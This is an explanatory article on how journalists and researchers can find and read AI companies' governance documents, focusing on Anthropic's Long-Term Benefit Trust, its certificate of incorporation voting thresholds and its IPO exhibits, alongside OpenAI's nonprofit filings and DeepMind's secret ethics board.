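# Auditing and outside scrutiny of AI companies' unpublished governance documents

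## Which documents decide who controls an AI company, and which are private

Several companies that build advanced AI have set up a trust, board, committee or foundation and told the public that it can hold management to the company's safety commitments. Whether it can depends on the company's governance documents, which set out who may decide, appoint, remove, veto or amend. Some of these documents are in public registers, but many are not, which leaves journalists and researchers outside the company with little more than its own summary to go on. Outside scrutiny means trying to find or obtain the documents, read them as a lawyer would, and compare them with what the company has claimed and done.

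### Who runs a company

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies the usual pattern of control. Stockholders own the company, elect its directors and can remove them. The directors, acting as a board, choose and supervise the chief executive and other officers, who run the business and hire everyone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described this structure when it announced its own oversight body in 2023, and identified a weakness in it, which is that only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors. All formal pressure on directors therefore comes from people with money in the company, while people harmed by an AI system have no vote.

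AI companies have added bodies at different levels of this chain. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees, takes over part of the stockholders' role. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Trust appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the commercial company but appoints and removes all of its directors. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. At the staff level, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of new models and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

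A trust that elects directors can change who makes a company's decisions, but it does not make those decisions itself. Anthropic said in its announcement that it expected its board, not the trustees, to make the consequential decisions. An advisory group, by contrast, sees decisions up close but has no vote on them.

### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of these for-profit companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding charter.

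The duty to balance is weak. Under section 365, a director meets it toward the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Directors owe no duty, on account of the public benefit, to the people who are supposed to benefit. Section 367 restricts who may sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion, so only very large investors could sue. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public interest to sue.

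Section 366 deals with reporting, and it asks for less than the name of the form might suggest. At least once every two years the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement has four parts:

- the objectives that the board has set;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- factual information based on those standards;
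- an assessment of how far the company succeeded.

The board therefore chooses the goals and the standards for measuring progress, and the company assesses itself. Section 366 does not require the company to publish the statement or to have a third party certify anything. The company's charter or bylaws may add either requirement, or require statements more often, and whether they do is one of the first things for an outsider to check. Even a published statement might not show who controls the company, because none of its four parts concerns who can elect, remove or overrule anybody.

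### The documents

A single document rarely determines who controls a company. The table covers a private company under Delaware law. If the company lists on a stock market, several of these documents become public.

| Document | What it settles | Who can see it by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (the founding charter) | The company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that each class carries | Anyone who orders a copy from the state | The board and the stockholders together; a class of shares may have its own veto |
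| Bylaws | Meetings, voting procedure, officers | Directors and stockholders; a private company need not publish them | The stockholders, and the board too if the certificate allows it |
| Trust agreement | The trustees' powers and duties, how they take office, how the trust can change or end | The trustees and the company | Whoever the agreement names, which may include people other than the trustees |
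| Voting and investors' rights agreements | How the signatories must vote, which decisions need an investor's consent, what information investors receive | The signatories | The signatories, usually by an agreed majority |
| Operating agreement | For a limited liability company, most of what the certificate and bylaws settle for a corporation | The company's members and managers | The members, on the terms that the agreement sets |
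| Committee mandate | A committee's tasks, its membership, and whether it decides or only advises | The board | The board that created the committee, unless a contract or a regulator binds it |
| Safety framework | Risk thresholds, required safeguards, who approves a release | Usually everyone, because the company chooses to publish it | The company's management or board |
| Board minutes | What the directors decided, and when | Directors; stockholders who can show a proper reason | Nobody, once the board has approved them, short of a recorded correction |

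Certificates of incorporation are especially useful to outsiders, who can use them to date a change in a company's stated purpose without asking the company for anything. Willison (2026) describes a folder of Anthropic's certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware and shared online. The earliest, from 2021, commits the company to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later ones, up to 2024, commit it instead to the long-term benefit of humanity.

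Delaware law requires a company's public certificate of incorporation to contain some terms and permits it to contain others. Under Section 102 of the state's corporation law, as reproduced in the Delaware General Assembly's *DE HB341*, a certificate "may also contain" provisions that define and limit the powers of directors and stockholders. A company's lawyers therefore have some choice about which terms to put in the certificate and which to put in a private contract, where they are harder for outsiders to see.

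The exact wording of a private document can matter a great deal. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a commentary on the company's restructuring, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's former limited liability company, under which the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against profit.

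Committee mandates also need careful reading. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), which comes from critics of the restructuring, describes the task of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security practices. Those verbs leave open whether the committee can stop anything. Stokel-Walker reports that a separate document, a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, lets the committee halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

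The table's last column often matters most. The OpenAI Foundation has "members" who elect its directors and approve amendments to its governing documents, but they are not a separate check on the board. According to the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, which includes OpenAI's *Schedule A (Form 990)*, the members are the people serving as directors at the time, so the directors elect the board and approve changes to their own rules.

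### A true claim that misleads

A hypothetical company, Northlake AI, has a certificate of incorporation that creates one special share, gives it to a trust, and lets the holder elect four of the seven directors. Northlake truthfully announces that an independent trust can appoint most of its board, and anyone who orders a copy of the certificate can confirm this.

Northlake also has two private contracts. Under the trust agreement, stockholders with two thirds of the votes can dissolve the trust, and the special share then lapses. The voting agreement requires two large investors, who together hold 30% of the votes, to vote as the founders do. The founders hold another 40%, so they control 70% of the votes and can dissolve the trust whenever they like. A reader needs both contracts and the list of shareholdings to work this out.

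An override clause lets others change, bypass or dissolve an oversight body without its consent. Such a clause can have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of its stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and explained that the structure was an experiment and might need correcting. The announcement did not give the percentages required.

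Northlake's announcement answers one question and leaves two others untouched. Any claim about an oversight body raises all three:

1. Does the power exist?
2. Can others remove it?
3. Is it used?

A reader can answer the first question from a certificate, trust agreement or mandate. Answering the second requires the amendment and dissolution clauses and any contract that ties votes together. Documents that grant powers don't help with the third, for which the evidence has to come from minutes and conduct.

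Formal control and actual control can also differ in ways that no clause predicts. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Within days, pressure from staff and investors, including Microsoft, brought him back without the need for an override clause, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board. An outsider who asks who actually controls a company should therefore ask who has leverage as well as who has legal power.

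### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and, as part of the deal, agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) describes how little the newspaper could find out about it. The public had learned of the board only through a leak to a technology news site. DeepMind then confirmed that the board existed and cited it as a sign of the company's leadership on ethics, but would not name the members or disclose what they discussed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in January 2016 that the company had convened the board, that it was internal and dealt with confidential matters, and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members.

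Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the newspaper that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised ethics board. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the board's silence, saying that a body for long-term questions should put working well ahead of working quickly. That is a fair reply to a complaint about speed, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret. By then DeepMind had set up a separate panel for its health projects, with named, unpaid members who were free to speak in public. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that the original board was still secret after the company created another, public ethics group.

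In 2019, 9to5Google relayed a report in the magazine *1843* that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The contract reportedly gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that DeepMind might build. If the report is right, a board whose membership was a matter of rumour held an extraordinary power. Whether Google could amend or end the agreement remained unknown. Google's stronger bargaining position was clear by 2021, when it called off years of talks about an independent legal structure for DeepMind, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

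The secrecy still makes accusations against a company hard to check. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Google's dealings with the US Department of War, accuses the company of breaking a condition of the DeepMind sale by letting the department use its models for autonomous weapons, among other things. The accusation may be correct, but without the text of the conditions, outsiders can neither confirm it nor clear Google.

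### OpenAI's withdrawn promise

OpenAI has offered to show its governing documents, which DeepMind never did. As a nonprofit, OpenAI files a public yearly return with the US tax authority, where it reports whether, and how, it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. In its *Schedule O (Form 990 or 990-EZ)* for 2018, OpenAI wrote "Documents available upon request." It gave the same answer for 2021, in a return submitted on 15 November 2022, according to its *Schedule R (Form 990)* (2022).

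In January 2024, Wired reported that OpenAI had abandoned the promise. OpenAI made the new position official in its tax return for 2024: "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The old answer only described the organisation's practice, so OpenAI could change it in a later return. An outsider who requested the documents in 2019 and kept copies would be better placed today than one who relied on the offer staying open.

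The exception "as required by law" still makes some documents public. The Foundation's yearly returns are public, and they let outsiders know that its members and directors are the same people. California also requires charities that do business in the state to register with its attorney general, and the registration of OpenAI (2017) is in a file that now circulates online under the title of the nonprofit's bylaws. Public benefit corporations file no such yearly return, as Willison points out in comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, explained to Stokel-Walker why outsiders generally find it hard to judge how well companies are governed: "they're not required to make very much public".

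### Why companies keep these papers private

Private companies in every industry normally keep their contracts and minutes confidential, and AI companies have reasons for doing so that should be described fairly.

Investors' agreements combine control terms, such as which decisions need an investor's consent, with commercial terms, such as the share price and who gets paid first in a sale. A company that published them would reveal some of its finances to rivals and show the next investor what terms the last one got. Large AI developers raise money so often that they are nearly always negotiating with investors or about to start.

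Security is a stronger concern in AI than in most businesses. Minutes and committee papers may describe a model's dangerous capabilities or an unfixed gap in the defences around it. Directors may also speak less frankly about a risk if they expect strangers to read the record. Hassabis gave a similar reason for DeepMind's board.

Some of the documents concern individuals. OpenAI's directors and officers complete a conflict-of-interest form every year, and such forms can list a family's investments and outside jobs. Trustees with a say over a very valuable company might reasonably want to keep their addresses and finances from people who want to pressure them.

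A company may also keep an agreement private because it expects to rewrite it and fears that the public will treat each version as a permanent pledge. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not yet ready to present its Trust as an example for others.

These reasons are strongest for minutes, prices and personal details, and much weaker for a clause that sets how many votes it takes to dissolve a trust.

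## Turning a promise into questions and searching public records

Anthropic claims that its Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent and can elect a majority of the company's board. An outsider cannot check the claim in that form, because words such as "independent" and "can" each stand for several legal terms, which the company may have settled in different contracts with different people. The first step is to split the claim into questions, each narrow enough to answer from a single clause.

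### A list of questions

One way to do this is to go through the claim word by word.

| Words in the claim | Questions for a clause to answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "independent" | Who appoints the trustees, for how long, and who can remove them? | Trust agreement |
| "trust" | Who can sue to enforce the trustees' duties? | Trust agreement |
| "can" | Who can amend or dissolve the trust, or cancel its shares, and by what vote? | Certificate of incorporation (the article on amendments); trust agreement |
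| "elect" | Can the trust also remove directors? Does any contract dictate whom it elects? | Certificate; voting agreement |
| "a majority of the board" | How many seats, out of how many, from what date? Which decisions need more than a majority? | Certificate; investors' rights agreement |
| (missing from the claim) | What information must the trustees receive, and what may the company withhold? | Certificate; any information agreement |

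A useful question has an answer that a lawyer could point to on a page, such as "What share of the votes can cancel the Trust's shares against the trustees' wishes?" rather than "Is the Trust strong?" If the threshold were 51%, an ordinary majority of stockholders could cancel the shares, but at 95%, one investor with 6% of the votes could prevent it. It also helps to write down in advance which answers would count against the company, because almost any figure can look reasonable to someone who has just found it.

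### Ordering and comparing certificates

The certificate of incorporation is the natural place to begin. Delaware's Division of Corporations has a free online search by company name that shows a company's file number and date of incorporation, but not its documents. An outsider can order those from the division with the company's name and file number, and doesn't need to give a reason or tell the company. One person paid $60 for Anthropic's March 2025 certificate.

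An order for the current rules should include the company's last restated certificate and every later filing. A restated certificate is Delaware's term for a rewrite of the whole text, which a start-up usually files when it raises money because the new investors' shares need their own terms. The company may later file a short amendment that changes a single article, which leaves the current rules spread over two documents. In June 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes a blog on AI companies' safety practices, ordered past versions of Anthropic's certificate as well as the current one. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes what he found.

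Copies may arrive as scans, which first have to be converted to text. Software can then mark the differences between two versions, though it works best one article at a time, because a new class of shares shifts every later paragraph. The articles on directors, each class's votes and amendments are worth reading slowly. The definitions are too, since a company can change a rule by changing what a word covers. A new condition in the middle of a long sentence is easier to miss than a rewritten mission statement like the one Willison noticed.

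Anthropic added such a condition between its September 2023 and March 2025 certificates. Certain board decisions could now need the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders (investors whose shares carry special rights) or at least 61% of the directors. The certificate did not list those decisions, so a reader would have needed the Investors' Rights Agreement, a private contract, to identify them.

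Three directors make up 60% of a board of five, so a Trust that had elected three could have held a majority and still needed the vote of another director for anything on the private list. Outsiders could not tell whether the list covered routine financial matters or the dismissal of the chief executive. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), reports that the clause was gone from the certificate by September 2026. The writer suspects that the Investors' Rights Agreement still gives the investors' director some powers. Comparing certificates can show when a clause disappeared, but not whether the power moved into a contract.

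A few searches will find most references to private agreements. Phrases such as "as defined in", "as set forth in" and "pursuant to" often come just before an agreement's name. Capitalised terms are also worth checking, because a certificate that uses one without defining it must take the definition from somewhere else. Anthropic's certificate mentions "Founders (as defined in the Voting Agreement)", so even the definition of whose shares count as founders' shares is in a contract that outsiders cannot read. Exceptions can suggest who is party to an agreement. The certificate's rules on transfers of the Trust's shares exempt the Trust's entry into the Voting Agreement, from which loops infers that the Trust is a party to it.

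### What the company and its lawyers disclosed

Anthropic answered some of the questions itself in September 2023. It had created a new class of shares, Class T, and given them to the Trust. The shares let the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. That number would grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who would serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

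*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gave more detail. It was written by three lawyers who had helped to design and draft the arrangement as the company's outside counsel. John Morley teaches law at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They are a good source on what the documents contain but, because the company was their client, a less reliable one on whether the terms are wise.

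They add that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, before choosing a new trustee. The trustees still make the choice, and Anthropic described it that way in 2026 when it announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Because terms last one year, trustees can drop a colleague by not re-electing him or her. Neither the company nor its lawyers explained whether anyone could remove a trustee mid-term.

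Under a separate agreement with Anthropic, trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain purposes listed in the agreement, of which the lawyers give two examples: protecting customers' confidential information, and avoiding effort or expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The certificate also requires the company to warn the Trust before certain major steps. The trustees get five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with half or more of the total votes. Stein-Perlman wished in AI Lab Watch that the threshold were 2% rather than 50%, but admitted that he did not know how much the lower figure would burden the company. The transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model also requires notice, according to loops. Notice does not give trustees the power to block a step, so those who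 objected would have to act through the directors they had elected.

Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal instead of serving named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. A purpose trust has nobody in that position, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement specify who may enforce it. The Trust Agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but the lawyers don't specify the size of the stake or the length of time.

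They describe three ways to make amendments that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors can agree on one, but only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can impose a change without the trustees.

### The dispute over the override clause

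Anthropic justified the stockholders' override by saying that the Trust was an experiment, but it did not want stockholders to be able to bypass the trustees easily when the stakes were high. The required supermajority would therefore rise as the Trust gained seats, so changes would become harder as the company gained experience with the Trust and its technology became more powerful.

Morley and colleagues also justify the override as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' own actions that protects stockholders' interests. The two justifications cover different situations. Trustees could simply consent to the repair of a drafting error, so the override matters only when they refuse. There is a reasonable case for it even then, because the trustees elect their own successors and would be unlikely to vote themselves out if they became negligent or used their seats for some private cause.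 But a stockholder could use the same clause against trustees who were doing exactly what the company had promised.

Stein-Perlman had made the critics' case earlier in 2024, in a post for AI Lab Watch titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that stockholders could overrule the Trust by a supermajority whose size Anthropic had not announced, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it easily. They might never need to vote, because trustees who knew that stockholders could strip them of power would avoid provoking them. He also thought Anthropic must have known which facts outsiders needed, and he could think of hardly any reason why publishing the percentages would hurt the company, except that they were weak.

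He objected only to the secrecy, and accepted that some other group should perhaps be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. One commenter on the post went further and said outsiders should expect governance bodies to be mediocre until a company shows otherwise, even if that may be hard to show.

The inference from Anthropic's silence turned out to be the weakest step. When Stein-Perlman ordered the certificate a little later, he found the percentages in it. Anthropic had filed them where anyone could get them for a few dollars, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide embarrassing numbers.

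### The vote needed to change the certificate

The certificate calls the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders can reach it either class by class or by a count of all the votes together. Both routes became more demanding in November 2025, a year after the Final Phase-In Date of November 2024. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition of that date as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion. An outsider could estimate the date from news of funding rounds but could not calculate it exactly, because it depended on when the board privately made that determination.

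| Whose agreement | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Class by class, all three needed:** founders' voting common shares | More than half | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred shares (from the first large funding round) | More than half | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred shares | More than half | At least 75% |
| **Or all votes together** | At least 75% | At least 85% |
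| **And, in either case, the board** | At least 75% | At least 75% |

Both ways of counting exclude non-voting preferred shares and the Trust's own shares. The board's 75% rule comes from the article on amendments, which Stein-Perlman's post numbers as both IX and XI, so anyone checking the rule may need to look under both.

A summary such as "85% of stockholders and 75% of the board" is therefore accurate for one route but omits the class-by-class route, which can require far fewer stockholder votes. Suppose a company's founders hold 30% of the votes, Series A investors 10%, later preferred investors 35%, and employees and other common stockholders 25%. Under the later rules, the class-by-class route needs 22.5% from the founders, 5% from the Series A investors and 26.25% from the later investors. That is 53.75% of all the votes, far less than 85%. Under the earlier rules, a little over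 37.5% would have been enough. The change could pass even if every employee voted against it.

Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" referred to this threshold, it was "odd and misleading", because until November 2025 simple majorities of three groups were enough. The requirement for Series A shares even fell slightly, from a majority to exactly half.

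Reassuringly, the class-by-class route cannot succeed without most of the founders' shares. Founders who together held more than 15% of the votes could also block the 85% route. In the invented company, investors could not override the Trust unless founders joined them. But the founders might not want to protect the Trust, and a Trust that depended on them would be a poor check on them.

The 75% board requirement itself protects the Trust, but how much depends on how many directors the Trust has elected. A five-member board needs four votes to approve an amendment. When the Trust could elect only one director, the other four could approve an amendment without that director's vote. From July 2024 it could elect two, and at least one of them would have had to agree. From November 2024 it could elect three, and at least two would have had to agree. If the rule survived the later expansion to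 seven seats, a full board now needs six votes, including at least three from the Trust's four directors. Directors are free to disagree with the trustees who elected them, but the trustees can replace them.

After studying the certificate, Stein-Perlman reported finding no major problems and called this a small point in Anthropic's favour. He added that he lacked the training to spot a well-hidden loophole and that a corporate law expert should read it too.

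He then tried to work out who held how many votes. A certificate gives the number of shares the company may issue in each class, but it does not name the holders. News of funding rounds was only partly helpful, because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors had which. He concluded, in the comments under the post, that the public record was not enough for the calculation, though he had learned enough to tentatively consider the threshold "super reasonable". By late 2025 it was also public that neither Google nor Amazon held voting shares, so the example that had made his original worry vivid no longer applied.

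In the same comments, he softened a second worry, that the right to "enforce" the Trust gave the company or its stockholders a hidden way to control the trustees. An unnamed person had told him that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. He had not verified this. It fits what the lawyers wrote about purpose trusts, but how reassuring it is depends on what the rules are. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. Another commenter asked whether this makes the trustees responsible for the company's profits, which only the wording of the Trust Agreement could settle. If they are responsible, a stockholder with the right to enforce the Trust might take them to court for caring too little about profit.

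### Testing the claim that the certificate has no override

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026, ahead of its stock market listing, and loops described the result on 7 October. The board now had four seats filled by the Trust, two by common stockholders and one by preferred stockholders. The Trust's 1,000 Class T shares had become one share. The chief executive broke tied board votes if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. One of the Trust's seats was empty at the time, so its three directors could no longer outvote the other three.

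By elimination, loops inferred that the override was in the unpublished Trust Agreement. Anthropic had acknowledged that an override existed, but nothing in the certificate let other stockholders overrule the Trust. The certificate's procedure for turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock.

The elimination left out amendment of the certificate itself. If the certificate can be amended without the Trust's votes, the Trust can be overridden even without a clause labelled "override". Under the 2024 text, stockholders who reached the Transfer Approval Threshold could change the Class T terms with the support of 75% of the board, and the Trust's own shares did not count. On its face that is an override, though a tightly constrained one, because most of the Trust's directors would have to agree.

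Stein-Perlman read another clause, Article IV(D)(5)(a), as forbidding Anthropic to disempower the holder of the Class T stock for as long as that stock exists. A neighbouring provision appeared to keep the stock in existence until the Trust chose to convert it. Together these would give the trustees a permanent veto over changes to the Trust's powers, and loops would be right that the certificate contains no override. Stein-Perlman thought that this reading "seems crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood the clause. One reason to share his doubt is that lawyers usually try to read a document so that each part has some effect, and the elaborate voting threshold for changing the Trust's powers would have much less effect if the Trust could veto every such change.

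The drafters' account is also evidence against loops. Morley and colleagues write that the Trust Agreement, the certificate and the main agreements between the Trust and the company all use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for material amendments, including amendment by the supermajority of stockholders acting alone. If that is accurate, the override was in both the certificate and the Trust Agreement from the start. Anthropic might have removed it from the certificate in September 2026, and readers can check the article on amendments in the new version.

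The Trust Agreement does contain an override, as loops said and the lawyers had already disclosed. The further claim that the certificate contained no override is probably wrong for the 2024 version and unproven for the later one.

The Trust Agreement may be easier to amend than the certificate. An amendment to the certificate has to pass the board, where the Trust's directors can resist it. An amendment to the Trust Agreement may not have to, since the lawyers mention no board vote when they describe the stockholders' supermajority. If stockholders used such an amendment to install trustees of their own choosing, the Class T share would keep all its rights under the certificate, but the new trustees could elect different directors or give the Trust's consent to converting the share. The protections in the public certificate therefore depend on the private agreement's rules about who may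 be a trustee.

### What outsiders could not find out by early October 2026

Three years after the announcement, an outsider who had read everything available could answer the questions about the number of seats, the election of trustees and the vote needed to amend the certificate. Several others led to documents that the public could not see:

- **Amending the Trust Agreement.** Did it take the same percentages as the certificate, and did the board have to agree? Could stockholders dissolve the Trust, or only change it?
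- **Removing a trustee.** Could anyone do it before the year was up, and for what reasons?
- **The holders of the votes.** Who counted as a founder, and how were the votes divided among founders, early investors and later ones? The board could issue more of the shares that the certificate authorised by a simple majority, so the division could also change.
- **The Voting Agreement.** If the Trust was a party, did the contract limit whom it could elect, or let somebody else direct its vote?
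- **Enforcement.** How big a stake did stockholders need before they could sue the trustees, and did the trustees owe any duty to protect profits?
- **Withheld information.** On what grounds, beyond the lawyers' two examples, could Anthropic refuse a request from the trustees?

After all this work, Stein-Perlman asked only that Anthropic announce major changes to the Trust promptly, and that it either publish the Trust Agreement or let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. In October 2026, loops asked for the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement, and guessed that the listing might lead to their publication within a month or two. Anthropic made its registration statement public later that month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi interpreted it to mean that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them.

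## What a stock market listing makes a company disclose

On 22 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic published its registration statement, the disclosure document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The statement listed the Trust Agreement, which outsiders had been requesting since at least 2024, among its exhibits (the charters and contracts that accompany it).

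### From the confidential draft to the annual report

A company usually begins by submitting a draft that only the SEC's staff can read. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one. The notice was a few sentences long and gave no price, number of shares or information about governance. SEC Rule 135 allows a company to announce a planned offering this way but limits what the notice may contain.

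SEC staff look for missing, unclear or unsupported statements and send their comments by letter. The company replies and submits a revised draft, often several times. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the company's oversight body is effective. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the shares or ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus (the part of the statement written for buyers), and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

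The company must publish the statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, in which executives present the offering to investors. Anthropic published on 26 October, and its shares were due to start trading on 19 November. Outsiders therefore had 24 days before trading to read papers that the company had spent almost five months revising in private. Some large investors had something of a head start because, according to the Journal's article, Anthropic's executives had already met them to gauge their interest.

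Anthropic was also less able to explain itself during those weeks, because "quiet period" rules limit what a company may say during an offering. It cited those rules when it declined to answer a columnist's questions about the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Anthropic's first public filing, of 26 October, left the price range and number of shares blank. Companies fill such blanks through amendments. Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company and its banks set the price, and a final prospectus follows within about two business days. Outsiders can find the terms that buyers received in that prospectus, not in the first filing.

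After the listing, the company must file an annual report on Form 10-K and shorter interim reports on Form 10-Q. Anthropic's first 10-K would be due by the end of March 2027. Before each annual meeting, the company must also send stockholders a proxy statement describing its directors, its board committees and its dealings with insiders.

Form 8-K, which covers important events between those reports, may be the most useful filing for someone checking an oversight body. The company generally has four business days to report an amendment to its certificate of incorporation or bylaws, or a director's departure. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. There would therefore be a public record if a director resigned in protest at the release of a model.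 The rule does not cover a trustee who resigned for the same reason, because trustees are not directors of the company. As loops pointed out in early October, the Trust has no duty to make public filings of its own.

### Which documents a company must file

Item 601 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the contents of filings, sorts exhibits into numbered categories. The table lists those most relevant to control.

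| Number | What the company files | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Certificate of incorporation and bylaws | Classes of shares, votes, the procedure for amendments |
| 4 | Documents that define the rights of holders of shares or debt | Investors' consent and information rights |
| 5 | A legal opinion letter, in which a law firm states that the new shares are valid | Nothing about whether an oversight body works |
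| 9 | Voting trust agreements | Who votes shares on behalf of others |
| 10 | Material contracts | Deals outside the ordinary course of business, and many contracts with directors, officers and large holders |
| 99 | Additional exhibits | Whatever else the company files |

Information is "material" if, roughly, a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company's lawyers have some discretion in applying this test, which is based on importance to investors rather than to people whom an AI system might harm.

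A company may redact parts of a material contract without asking the SEC first. Under Item 601(b)(10)(iv), each redacted passage must be immaterial and of a kind the company treats as private or confidential. The company must mark each redaction, and the SEC's staff can demand the unredacted text. Separate provisions let companies leave out personal details and many of the schedules attached to a contract, though they must list the omitted schedules.

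These rules deal quite well with two of the reasons companies give for secrecy. A company can publish the votes needed to dissolve a trust without revealing the price of computer chips or the trustees' home addresses.

### What Anthropic filed

Luis Rijo, founder of the trade publication PPC Land, gives the best available account of the exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). He counted 33 exhibits on the day of the filing. Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 are the charter documents and bylaws. Exhibits 4.1 to 4.7 include an investors' rights agreement, and the material contracts include a stockholders' agreement. Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 are what Rijo calls the trust and founder agreements.

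Anthropic therefore filed both agreements rather than only summaries. Whether it filed them in full is unconfirmed, because an exhibit list gives only titles. Readers can check the two documents for "[***]", which marks Anthropic's redactions, and for schedules that the text mentions but the exhibit lacks. They can also check whether Exhibit 99.2 is the operating agreement of Founder LLC, the company through which the co-founders hold their Class F share, since "Founder agreement" could describe another contract. The operating agreement would normally contain the founders' rules for voting that share.

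Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. The missing terms include chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and some of the prices at which debt converts into shares. Most of these terms have little to do with oversight, but the revenue targets might be relevant. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on them, which gives management a reason to grow quickly, and outsiders cannot see how much growth the targets require.

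Anthropic's lawyers may have filed the Trust Agreement under category 99, the catch-all, because they concluded that category 9, which covers voting trusts, did not apply. In an ordinary voting trust, stockholders hand their shares to a trustee who votes for them, whereas Anthropic created a special share and issued it to its Trust. The redaction rule for material contracts does not obviously extend to category 99, so the Trust Agreement is less likely to have redactions like those in commercial contracts. But the choice of category could also affect whether the public sees amendments. Item 601 requires a company to file changes to the exhibits of its annual and quarterly reports, so an outsider should check whether Anthropic's first annual report lists the Trust Agreement. If it does not, Anthropic might have more freedom to decide whether a later change is important enough to disclose.

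Some of the exhibits disclose arrangements that outsiders could not have deduced from Anthropic's public claims about the Trust. In two irrevocable proxies, charities that own Anthropic shares give their votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Another document creates a class of voting stock for employees, who lose it if they join a competitor.

Other documents seem to be missing. Rijo's summary does not mention the Voting Agreement that the old certificate relied on, though such agreements normally end when a company lists, so Anthropic may have had no reason to file it. The summary also omits any committee mandate and the separate agreement on the trustees' access to information that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, unless that agreement is the stockholders' agreement under another title. These absences still need to be confirmed, because the groups Rijo describes add up to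 32 exhibits, one short of his total, and Anthropic could have added more by amendment.

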